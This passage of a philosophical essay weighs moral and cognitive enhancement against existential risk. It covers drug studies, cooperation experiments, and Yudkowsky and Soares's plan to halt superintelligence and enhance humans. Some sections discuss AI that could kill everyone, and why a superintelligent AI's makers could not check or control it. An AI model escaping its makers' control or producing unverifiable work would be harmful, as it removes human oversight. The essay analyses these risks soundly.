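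The second reply matters more here. In the lottery, people risk death for a gain in comfort, but better science could also reduce the risk of death. Someone who cared only about survival should accept a 1 per cent risk from enhancement if enhanced scientists would reduce other risks by 2 per cent. But Fenton doesn't show that they would, and climate change is a weak example because Ord estimates that it adds very little to the risk of extinction.

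Harris's version of the objection is that while the world waited for moral enhancement, people would go on dying of diseases that more intelligent researchers might have cured. He also argues that wickedness is only part of the danger. Martin Rees, whose gloomy forecasts Harris cites, warned that a global village will have its global village idiots. Greater intelligence might prevent their accidents, but better morals wouldn't.

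*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* rejects the charge that Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They ask why people can't have both, with some of the faster research going towards moral enhancement. But their critics had some reason to read them that way. Fenton quotes a line from the 2008 paper that it will be "bad for us" if scientific knowledge keeps growing even by traditional means, and Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote another about reasons "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". The 2013 position is easier to defend, but it gives up most of the case for delaying cognitive enhancement.

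J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon make the more basic objection that no one can pursue one kind of enhancement without the other. They argue that enhancing a person's thinking means aiming at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than collecting facts. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make everyday decisions. Derek lacks wisdom, which they regard as both the highest cognitive good and a moral good. Moral improvement, in turn, requires good reasoning.

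This may be the right account of flourishing, but it doesn't make cognitive enhancement any safer. A drug that improved a terrorist's memory and technical reasoning would make him more dangerous, even if philosophers declined to call the result an enhancement. For survival, the only question that matters is whether methods that raise IQ also tend to make people behave better.

In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), Gordon and Viola Ragonese propose a way round the delays. They would at first offer cognitive enhancement only to researchers who are trying to develop moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective method, moral enhancement would be available to everyone, and anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept it first.

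In the model above, the first stage is fairly safe. Even if 1,000 enhanced researchers gained the power to destroy civilisation, they would add only about one in a million to the yearly risk, provided they were no more dangerous than other people. That assumption may be wrong. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. He died before a trial, and a panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. The enhanced researchers' discoveries would also spread to other people once published.

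The bigger difficulty is that the plan suits only methods that work on adults. Existing drugs would help the researchers very little, and the more promising genetic methods start with an embryo. Nobody can tell which embryos will grow up to study moral enhancement. The second stage has a similar problem, since parents would accept the entry requirement for a child.

### Whether intelligent people cooperate more

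Harris expects better reasoning to improve conduct. His example is racism, which rests partly on false beliefs and which education, law and public disapproval have reduced. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Experiments on cooperation test a small part of this disagreement.

In 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published an experiment that split volunteers into higher and lower scorers on a test of abstract reasoning. Volunteers played only with others in their own group and didn't know how the groups had been chosen. In the main game, two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four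 rounds on average.

Betrayal gains a player 2 points immediately but loses more later if the partner retaliates. Two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each, while a player who betrays in the first round, and whose partner never cooperates again, can expect 125. The high-scoring and low-scoring groups began by cooperating about equally often. With practice, the high-scoring groups came close to full cooperation, while the low-scoring groups cooperated less. The difference disappeared when the researchers made another round less likely, so the more intelligent players seem to have been responding to the long-term reward.

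The researchers also compared groups by personality. Agreeable and conscientious people cooperated more at first, but this effect, unlike that of intelligence, did not last. In a later experiment, the same team mixed players of different intelligence. The less intelligent players earned considerably more than they had when playing only each other, while the more intelligent players' earnings fell by a smaller amount. Garett Jones's earlier review of 36 experiments at American universities between 1959 and 2003 found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

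These results give some support to Harris. They are most relevant to governments, which deal with the same rivals year after year and can lose the benefits of an arms treaty by cheating. But the players only wanted points, and cooperation was the best way to get them. The prospect of losing future benefits wouldn't deter someone who wants to end civilisation.

If one person in a billion attempts mass destruction each year, a laboratory game with several hundred volunteers will almost certainly include none of them. Greater intelligence could make nearly everyone more cooperative and still make the few exceptions more dangerous. Cooperation can also serve destructive ends, as it did when Aum Shinrikyo's scientists worked together to build a nerve gas factory.

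### The case in *Unfit for the Future*

Persson and Savulescu developed their remedy in a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, and summarised its argument in a 2017 article. They argue that for most of the species' history, people lived in small groups and had tools that affected only their immediate surroundings, so evolution favoured people who cared about their relatives and neighbours and about the near future. Modern technology can affect strangers on the other side of the world, and its effects can last for centuries, but human moral psychology has changed very little.

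They describe several of its limits. Sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, so the thought of 100 victims moves us hardly more than the thought of one. People worry less about a painful operation if it is postponed by a day. And they feel much less responsible for what they allow to happen, or cause together with millions of others, than for what they cause themselves. This helps explain why few people feel guilty about their share of climate change.

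As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis and that drugs, genetic changes or other interventions in the brain could therefore affect them. As evidence, they cite twin studies and average differences between men and women. Björn Wallace and colleagues' 2007 study of Swedish twins does suggest that genes explain over 40 per cent of the variation in how people respond to unfair offers of money. But a trait can have a biological basis and still respond to education, as *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* acknowledges. Persson and Savulescu reply that education mostly teaches people what is right, but many people lack the motivation to do it.

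Persson and Savulescu also think that moral progress has been far too slow. Yet they quote Steven Pinker's calculation that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. Anthropologists dispute his figures for tribal warfare, but if they are even roughly right, laws, trade and education have reduced the rate of violent death by about 95 per cent without any change to human biology. Persson and Savulescu reply that weapons are now so powerful that one outbreak of violence could end life on Earth.

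The book deals with two dangers that call for different amounts of moral change. Climate change is a problem of widespread indifference, so making most voters somewhat more concerned about strangers and future generations could do a lot to solve it, though Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, considers the ecological crisis more complex than this. The other danger is a few terrorists with an engineered virus. Bostrom argues that improving people's motives does little to prevent such an attack unless it changes nearly every potential attacker. Moral enhancement is therefore better suited to climate change, which is less likely to cause extinction.

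### Compulsory, covert and voluntary versions

The people most in need of moral enhancement may be the first to refuse it. Suppose 90 per cent of the people able to destroy civilisation accept a perfect treatment, but the 10 per cent who refuse include four-fifths of those who would ever attack. The danger then falls by only a fifth. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them".

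Harris objects that this would take away people's freedom. He quotes God's claim in Milton's *Paradise Lost* to have made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must. He says he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to make that choice when the time came. He also doubts that any drug could remove only bad impulses. Anger at a murderer and hatred of foreigners are both strong aversions, and a treatment that weakened one might weaken the other.

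Persson and Savulescu reply to the first objection with a dilemma. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their actions, a morally enhanced person would be as free as someone who is naturally good and reliably does the right thing. If freedom instead requires actions that nothing fully determines, no treatment could fully control behaviour, so some freedom would remain. They conclude that the treatment does not reduce freedom in either case.

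The dilemma applies to a treatment that people choose, but it is less convincing for one that others impose on them. A person might be able to act freely after an operation and still have a serious complaint that it was done without consent. Persson and Savulescu accept that compulsion needs a justification. They point out that every society already coerces its members through criminal law and the upbringing of children, and that moral enhancement would probably work best on children.

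A compulsory programme, like the surveillance Bostrom describes, would have to cover the whole world. An authority able to treat everyone on Earth could probably also inspect every laboratory, which wouldn't require a drug that doesn't yet exist.

Parker Crutchfield, an American ethicist, argued in 2019 that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it should also be covert. He reasons that compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, and that a secret programme would do more than an open one for the values of public health, which he takes to include liberty and autonomy as well as utility and equality. A secret programme would reach people who would refuse an open one, but somebody would have to make the substance and distribute it in every country without a leak. If the secret came out, people might stop trusting vaccines and drinking water, which would weaken other defences.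 Secrecy would also make it harder to notice that the treatment was doing harm.

The philosopher Vojin Rakić defends voluntary moral bioenhancement. In 2014 he accused Persson and Savulescu of a "survival-at-any-cost bias", that is, of putting the survival of the species above the freedom that makes human life valuable. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) argue that preventing self-made catastrophes without better morals would require so much surveillance and coordination that it could lead to totalitarian rule. They want to avoid both totalitarianism and extinction by creating "morally enhanced post-persons", who reliably act on superior moral judgement. People would choose to become post-persons or to create them.

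Rakić and Ćirković are especially critical of the "God machine", an imaginary device that Savulescu and Persson described in a 2012 paper. The device removes a person's wish to do something seriously immoral as soon as the wish forms. Rakić and Ćirković call it a "police machine" and ask who would control it. They argue that compulsory enhancement already does some existential harm because freedom is an essential part of being human. This stretches the idea of existential risk a long way, since a compulsory drug that made people slightly more patient would hardly destroy humanity's potential.

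Their own solution has two weaknesses. First, a voluntary programme has no effect on an attacker who declines to join. Like Walker's posthumans, those who did join would still have to restrain everyone else, which would require the surveillance and coordination that Rakić and Ćirković hoped to avoid. Second, they define post-persons as making better moral judgements, and so conclude that post-persons would be justified even in deciding to wipe out ordinary humans. They consider this unlikely, since post-persons would presumably feel a duty to the people who had made their existence possible. But ordinary humans would still have to accept their own destruction if post-persons approved of it, so the plan does not guarantee their survival.

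All these versions share what Persson and Savulescu call the bootstrapping problem. If people are morally unfit to handle powerful technology, they may also be unfit to handle moral enhancement, itself a powerful technology. A government could define morality as loyalty to itself, for example. Persson and Savulescu admit that they can't rule this out, but reply that doing nothing is also very risky and that the process should become safer as the people running it become more moral. This could work if the first steps were small and reversible, but it could just as easily go wrong if the first mistake made people less willing to question their rulers.

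### What the candidate drugs do

Much of the early hope for a moral drug centred on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between parents and children. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave volunteers either an oxytocin nasal spray or a placebo, then let them entrust money to a stranger who could keep it all. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of the 29 given the placebo.

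Later studies did not support this result. A 2015 review by Gideon Nave and colleagues found no reliable effect of oxytocin on trust across attempts to repeat the experiment. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a much larger replication with 677 participants and again found no overall effect. Their team included Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original experiment.

Trust would be an odd target in any case, because more trusting people might be easier for an attacker to deceive. Some evidence also suggests that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. In a 2011 study by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, Dutch men chose whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Those who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice a man with an Arab or German name than one with a Dutch name. This kind of result frustrates Persson and Savulescu, who want to cure narrow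 sympathy. Such an effect might not even count as moral enhancement under the definition in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, which requires that greater concern for one person not reduce concern for another.

The other main candidates are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which doctors prescribe for depression and anxiety. In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers one dose of the SSRI citalopram. The drug made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, and less likely to reject an unfair offer of money. Whether these changes are moral improvements depends on the moral theory. Persson and Savulescu doubt the traditional rule that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so by their standards the drug may have made people's judgements about harm worse.

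In 2015, Crockett's team tested 175 volunteers, some on citalopram, some on a drug that raises dopamine and the rest on placebos. The volunteers could give up money to prevent painful electric shocks. Those on placebos paid about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare a stranger. Those on citalopram paid about 60 pence and 73 pence. Citalopram seems to have made people more averse to causing pain in general, because both groups valued preventing a stranger's pain about 1.2 times as much as preventing their own.

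Millions of people already take SSRIs for months or years, and there's no sign that this has made them unusually moral. A study of about 850,000 Swedish patients by Yasmina Molero and colleagues found that those aged 15 to 24 had 43 per cent more convictions for violent crime during periods on SSRIs than during periods off them. The patients may have been more unwell while taking the drugs, so this doesn't prove that SSRIs cause violence. But it suggests that the effects of a single dose in a laboratory are a poor guide to conduct in ordinary life.

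There is better evidence for drugs that act mainly on attention, such as the stimulant Ritalin, which Carter and Gordon list among the possible moral enhancers. In a 2012 study of more than 25,000 Swedish patients with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues found that men's crime rate was 32 per cent lower, and women's 41 per cent lower, while they were taking ADHD medication. These are large reductions in real crime, but they probably reflect better impulse control in people who had a disorder. Someone who spends years preparing a biological weapon doesn't have much trouble with impulse control, and the same drug might help him finish the work.

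Nobody has run a trial that measures anything like willingness to commit mass murder, and it's hard to see how anyone could. A drug might reduce ordinary assaults by a third without changing the behaviour of the few people willing to commit mass murder. Even a drug that cut *p* by a third for everyone would not offset a tenfold increase in *N*.

### What Persson and Savulescu now claim

Persson and Savulescu have become more careful about the biomedical part of their proposal. In 2017 they called it "cautious" and accepted that people could misuse moral enhancement, that it would have to work alongside education and legal reform, and that the science was too young to show whether a safe and effective treatment would be found. They argued only that the need was great enough to justify the research. They had already conceded in 2013 that discovering the techniques might take too long.

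In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu respond to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the distant future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They agree about the motives but doubt the conclusion, because people often harm strangers while seeking an advantage for themselves or their families, and also make mistakes. Since harm is so easy to cause, it may outweigh the good even if very few people are malicious. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement, including the biomedical kind, is necessary to safeguard the future, and that cognitive enhancement may be necessary too, so that people can foresee the effects of their actions.

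This addition brings them closer to Harris, and it answers his complaint that they ignored accidents. But the claim of necessity goes further than their evidence. In the model, humanity can become safer by reducing the number of people with dangerous means or by stopping more of their attempts, even if nobody's character improves. In their conclusion, they call for moral improvement by "whatever available means that are safe and effective", which at present means education, law and upbringing.

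## Whether to enhance humans before building advanced AI

Persson and Savulescu fear that intelligent people might do harm on purpose, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear an accident that today's researchers may not be intelligent enough to avoid. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone unless its makers have solved alignment, and they think nobody is close to solving it. They therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by treaty, and they suggest using the time to make some people much more intelligent.

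### Halt first, then enhance

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an international body monitor every large collection of advanced AI chips. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without this monitoring. Governments would also ban research into more efficient AI methods, because these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If a country refused to stop, the others would have to be willing to destroy its data centres.

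The ban is meant to be temporary. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds more intelligent than its own. They want whoever eventually does so to get it right the first time.

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's AI researchers to alchemists. An alchemist could feel sure he was learning to turn lead into gold, and he couldn't tell this feeling from real knowledge. His mistake did the world little harm, but a mistaken theory about superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can do better, because Einstein worked out general relativity from a few hints, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. They hope that people one or two steps beyond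 Einstein would learn to see their own biases until "whenever they expect to succeed, they do succeed".

Many AI researchers would rather give the alignment problem to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve what the best human scientists can't would already be dangerous, and that its makers couldn't check its answer. They trust enhanced humans more because such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They admit that a team of geniuses might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they propose starting with people who are visibly kind, raising their intelligence slowly and employing them in an institution with well-designed incentives.

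The treaty is the essential part of the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", since even geniuses couldn't solve alignment in the middle of an arms race. They say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, describe it as "just one of many examples" of what to do after a shutdown, and offer to work with people who want the treaty but dislike enhancement. Yudkowsky went further in an online discussion, where he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". He added that any group still needing his hints about alignment should "wait and augment harder", which comes close to saying that unenhanced people will never align a superintelligence.

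Some people who share his fear of AI doubt that. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that alignment research has made little progress because it is a young field with a small budget, and that more time and money might be enough. Another suggests that if the researchers' main fault is overconfidence, a more careful organisation could correct it without changing anyone's brain, for example by paying a rival team to find flaws in every proposal and letting that team block a launch.

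Research on bias gives this suggestion some support. In 2013, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed studies of "myside bias", the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's existing beliefs. They found that more intelligent people were hardly less prone to it. Most of the volunteers were students, so the studies can't show how people more intelligent than Einstein would think. But the finding is relevant because Yudkowsky and Soares hope that greater intelligence will help people see past their own favourite theories.

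Another participant in the LessWrong discussion asks why someone with an IQ of 200 could control an AI with an IQ of 400 any better than someone with an IQ of 80 could control a person with an IQ of 200. The reply is that nobody would have to control the AI if its designers had given it the right motives. That is the correct aim, but the designers would still have to predict how the AI's motives will develop as it becomes far more intelligent than they are. Nobody knows how much human intelligence that takes, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know.

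### Arguments that more intelligence would lower the risk

Benson-Tilsen asks whether a world with many more highly intelligent people would be safer from AI, which is a broader question than whether a team of geniuses could solve alignment. In his 2025 essay, he says he partly defers to Yudkowsky and gives the short argument described earlier, that less intelligence wouldn't make humanity safer and that the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best.

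Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test in 2006 as a check against bias towards the status quo. Under the test, people who think it would be bad to raise some trait consider whether it would also be bad to lower it. If they think so, they should explain why the present level happens to be best. Bostrom and Ord also use a story to test the same intuition. A chemical in the water supply is going to make everyone less intelligent, so doctors give people a lasting treatment that cancels the effect. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless they undo the treatment. Few would want to undo it, which suggests that opposition to enhancement often comes from attachment to the way things are.

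But Benson-Tilsen's first step is doubtful if AI is as dangerous as he believes. If nobody had ever had an IQ above 130, humanity might never have invented the transistor, let alone AGI. It would have faced mainly natural hazards, which pose very little risk of extinction. Someone who expects AGI to be fatal could reasonably answer that lower intelligence would have made extinction less likely. Benson-Tilsen can reply that nuclear weapons and computer chips already exist, and that a less able population would have to manage them. This is a better argument, but it depends on what enhanced people would do in today's world, and we can't learn that from the reversal test.

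He also argues that people have to get AGI right at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Researchers who only want to make AI more powerful can learn by trial and error, since they would survive every failure before the fatal one, but those who want to make it safe have to foresee what will go wrong. Added intelligence should therefore help safety researchers more.

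The argument works only if researchers get no chance to practice alignment. Many researchers expect AI to become dangerous gradually, which would let them study and correct failures in weaker systems. If they are right, ordinary researchers have a better chance of solving alignment, and enhanced researchers have less of an advantage over them.

Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies promise that AGI will cure diseases, lengthen lives and make everyone richer. He argues that if millions of very able people were already doing these things, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AGI. A richer society would also have more to spend on watching AI developers. Yudkowsky and Soares's website also argues that enhancement would weaken the case for rushing.

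He has since made more modest claims about this effect. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for enhancement to help, he writes that it is "presumably not very large", because many people who build AI want money, power or status. Competition weakens the effect further. A government that feared a rival's AI wouldn't stop building its own because its scientists had cured cancer, and it could spend its wealth on data centres as well as inspectors.

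Finally, Benson-Tilsen thinks that more intelligent AI researchers might see that they were endangering themselves and stop. Those who didn't stop would find it harder to ignore warnings from large numbers of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed. He concedes that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when their careers depend on it, though he thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete. The record so far is discouraging, since AI companies have carried on even though Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers.

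### Whether AI would speed up more than alignment

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, offers a way to compare these effects. More able people would probably build superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare, but they would also prepare more competently. Bostrom points out that if every process sped up equally, nothing important would change, because events would happen earlier but in the same order. The effect of enhancement therefore depends on which kinds of progress it would speed up most. One clear benefit of faster progress is that humanity would spend fewer years poorly defended against asteroids, which wouldn't arrive any sooner.

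Suppose AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubled the pace of both from the start, they would take 15 and 20 years, and AGI would still come first. For alignment to be solved first, enhancement would have to multiply the pace of alignment research by over a third more than it multiplied the pace of AI development.

Bostrom would also like superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The same reasoning supports enhancing humans before building superintelligence if enhanced people could make AI much safer. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's forum post *New cause area* (2026) proposes the opposite order, in which people build an aligned AI first and then use it to develop enhancement safely. That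 would be an excellent plan if unenhanced researchers could align the AI, but the reason for enhancing people first is that they might not be able to.

*TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of Bostrom's reasoning on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, includes the claim that cognitive enhancement prepares people for superintelligence. It also includes the opposing claim that enhancement is too risky because it is itself a path to superintelligence.

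Benson-Tilsen (2026) takes the second possibility seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he tries to find every plausible way his own cause could increase the danger from AI. He says he doesn't believe all the arguments he lists, but that some give him real pause. His main worry is that AI research would make better use of the added intelligence than alignment research would.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes two kinds of AI research. "Red" research uses large data centres to push proven ideas as far as they will go. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, often using only conversation and ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up blue research more, because blue research depends most on difficult ideas. Inspectors would also find blue research much harder to detect. Red research would benefit too, since rich companies could recruit the most able young people. Some might join despite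 knowing the danger. Benson-Tilsen notes that people have continued to join AI companies despite years of public warnings.

Alignment research is harder to speed up than AI development, and adding more people helps it less. An AI developer can run thousands of experiments and see at once which ones work. In Benson-Tilsen's view, the most important alignment problems will appear only in a real AGI, so present experiments reveal little about them. New ideas about making AI more powerful also tend to combine with existing ones, whereas an advance in alignment often just rules out some possible solutions. He compares this to the P versus NP problem, an open question in computer science. Mathematicians have proved that several types of argument can't settle it, and a newcomer who hasn't mastered those results will probably waste years on an argument of one of these types.

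So the size of the gain matters. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment needs a few extraordinarily able people, while AI companies can use many people who are somewhat more able than average. Embryo selection, one of the methods closest to use, offers a few IQ points, and the methods that could produce someone more able than Einstein don't yet work in humans. If he is right, the first decades of enhancement could help AI developers more than alignment researchers.

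In his 2025 essay, he gives a partial answer, arguing that if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem in its own right, and solving it will take more intelligence. But the harm could come first, since a graduate can join an AI company at 22 but may need decades to change how society rewards scientists. The treaty is a better answer. If it closed the large AI companies, they couldn't recruit enhanced people, and most red research would end. Benson-Tilsen hopes for such a ban but doubts it could stop blue research, though he thinks social pressure might slow that research.

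Regulation may benefit even less from enhancement than alignment does. Persuading voters and politicians that AI is dangerous mostly takes time and patient explanation, and few people now alive are likely to receive strong enhancement. The average member of the United States Congress is in their late fifties. Someone born with enhanced intelligence in 2035 could be doing AI research by 2060 but wouldn't reach that age until the 2090s. Benson-Tilsen warns that the result could be sudden, just as a modest improvement in people's ability to hide money might overwhelm tax authorities.

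Yudkowsky and Soares expect human enhancement to help somewhat with designing treaties and social rules, a difficult intellectual task that they think more intelligent people would do better. This could matter for the technical side of a treaty, such as inventing a reliable way to detect hidden data centres. Young experts can do that work for older politicians, but they can't make the politicians want a treaty.

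### Whether enhanced people would be governable and wise

Society has long practice in raising and restraining people of ordinary ability, but it might be worse at both with people far more intelligent than anyone before them. Benson-Tilsen suggests in his 2026 essay that ordinary people would find it harder to understand what the highly intelligent were doing, notice when they were lying or persuade them that AI was dangerous. He also offers this as an answer to his own reversal test. Institutions have adapted to present levels of intelligence, so the present level could be best for now even if nothing else is special about it.

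This is a stronger objection to rapid change than to enhancement itself. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and schools, courts and governments coped. Part of that rise probably reflects practice with abstract questions, so the comparison is imperfect. Alignment is thought to need a few thousand people with abilities beyond those of anyone in history, and they would be a much greater shock than a slow rise in the average.

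The first people to use enhancement might be unusual in other ways. If most countries disapproved of it, the parents who used it anyway would tend to be people who ignore disapproval, and they might pass that attitude on to their children. A government that forced its citizens to accept enhancement might also force them to work on AI. If enhanced people formed a close community, they could all make the same mistake and be too sure of themselves to listen to anyone else.

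In 2025, Benson-Tilsen argued that wide access would prevent much of this. A technology can help a few people escape the rules if only they have it, but wide access also strengthens the majority who enforce those rules. He adds in the discussion of *New cause area* that enhanced children would come from varied families and differ greatly in ability, so no sharp line would separate them from other children. A commenter there objects that the inventors won't decide how societies use the technology, and gives the example of Bulgaria adopting enhancement, Romania banning it, and Bulgarians coming to see Romanians as inferior. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this would need careful work, and wants liberal democracies to develop the technology first.

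A dispute over human enhancement could damage the AI treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Benson-Tilsen worries that countries might fight over enhancement when they should be cooperating on AI, or that a government might rush to build AGI because a rival was raising a generation of geniuses. He estimates that only about 30 per cent of the public supports using reproductive technology to increase intelligence. A treaty that also required support for enhancement would therefore have far fewer supporters, so Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to keep the two proposals separate.

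Wide access to enhancement makes Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards harder to apply. They want their team to start with kind people, but the most promising methods work on embryos, and nobody can tell which embryo will grow into a kind adult. An institute could hire the kindest enhanced adults, but those it rejected would be just as intelligent and free to work elsewhere. In 2026, Benson-Tilsen assumed that anyone could use the technology, because he considered it unrealistic and unethical to limit access to good people only.

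He also considers the objection that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who gains the strength of an adult. This would be disastrous on its own, but there would be little danger if the child also gained an adult's self-control. A commenter points out that no test measures wisdom as IQ tests measure intelligence. Researchers would need such a test before they could calculate a polygenic score for wisdom, so parents may be able to select for IQ long before they can select for good judgement.

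Benson-Tilsen replies that wisdom is partly a matter of thinking well, and that if enough people receive strong enhancement, some will happen to be wise too. Suppose one person in a hundred has the necessary judgement, and that it is unrelated to IQ. Among 10,000 enhanced people, 100 would have both qualities, which might be enough for an alignment institute. But the other 9,900 would have great ability without the judgement, and AI companies would be glad to hire them. His reply is therefore much stronger if a treaty has already closed those companies.

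Another commenter calculates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and says that almost none of them are trying to reduce the danger from AI. The commenter gives the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who is not. This may be the most awkward fact for advocates of enhancement. Ten years ago these people might never have heard of the danger, but that no longer explains their inaction. The commenter concludes that "strategic competence", the ability to recognise which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement could create harder problems without making people any better at choosing which to solve.

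One reply points out that average scores differ between countries, so the commenter's number is probably too high. The commenter then had AI models redo the estimate and reported figures from 1 million to 7.5 million. The objection would still hold at either end of that range, but it shows only that high intelligence isn't *sufficient* to make people work on AI safety. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* implies that roughly 3,000 people work in the field. If 1,000 of them had an IQ above 145, one in 11,000 people in the commenter's original highly intelligent group would work on AI safety, compared with about one in four million of everyone else. The 1,000 is a guess, but even a much lower figure would mean that highly intelligent people were far more likely than others to work in the field.

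They are also more likely to build AI, so the balance between the two groups matters more than the size of either. For the commenter, the case for enhancement probably depends on how strategically competent people would be afterwards. Benson-Tilsen tentatively answers that enhancement would still be very valuable, but so would good upbringing and a culture in which enhanced children learn to think about consequences. He can't predict the upbringing or the culture, so his two essays leave it uncertain whether enhancement would reduce the danger if AI companies continued as they are, though the case for it is considerably better after a halt to AI development.

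### Whether there is time

Strong enhancement first has to be invented, and then the enhanced children have to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might have a working method within 5 to 10 years, so the first children would be born between about 2031 and 2036. He allows at least another 15 or 20 years before they could help, and a critic in the discussion of *New cause area* allows 20 to 25. On these estimates, they would begin serious research between 2046 and 2061. Another commenter expects strong enhancement to take about 50 years, because cautious regulators would want one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before allowing larger changes, though he calls this a wild guess.

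Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 differ by decades. At the early end, forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected it within a few years of 2030. At the late end were experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May, using a demanding definition that required AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050. Together, these answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

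Without a halt to AI development, human enhancement would have barely begun by the time AGI arrives, even on the later forecast of 2050. The oldest strongly enhanced children would then be about 19. Children from today's embryo selection would be about 24, but they would have gained only a few IQ points. If AGI arrives in 2030, as the early forecast has it, no strongly enhanced child will have been born.

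Benson-Tilsen thinks people are too confident in the early dates. He argues in the *FAQ* that current AI gained most of its skills by copying human work and still learns far less efficiently than people do, so researchers may lack important ideas. One commenter replies that the best models of 2026 already produce strong technical results. They expect AI to learn to set its own training tasks by about 2031 and then improve itself, though perhaps slowly for many years. Even on that view, the most dangerous systems could take a long time to arrive.

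Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come first. His calculation assumes a fixed chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. At 5 per cent a year, AGI has an even chance of arriving within 14 years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is 12.9 per cent after 40 years (0.95⁴⁰) and 7.7 per cent after 50 (0.95⁵⁰). If an enhanced generation could save humanity in year 40 instead of year 50, humanity would therefore be saved in an additional 5.2 per cent of possible futures. At 10 per cent a year, the gain is about 1 percentage point.

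The table includes his two cases and a third in which a treaty reduces the yearly chance to 1 per cent.

| Yearly chance of AGI | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Gain from being ready ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 points |

The last column rests on two large assumptions, that any AGI arriving before the enhanced generation is ready kills everyone and that the enhanced generation, once ready, succeeds. To relax these assumptions, let *f* be the chance that AGI is fatal without enhanced people's help and *g* the chance that it is fatal with their help. The gain is then the figure in the table multiplied by *f* − *g*. If *f* is 50 per cent and *g* is 25 per cent, the gain of 5.2 points falls to 1.3, and the gain of 1.0 falls to about 0.25. The calculation also treats the yearly chance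 of AGI as fixed, although Benson-Tilsen's own case against enhancement is that enhanced people might raise it.

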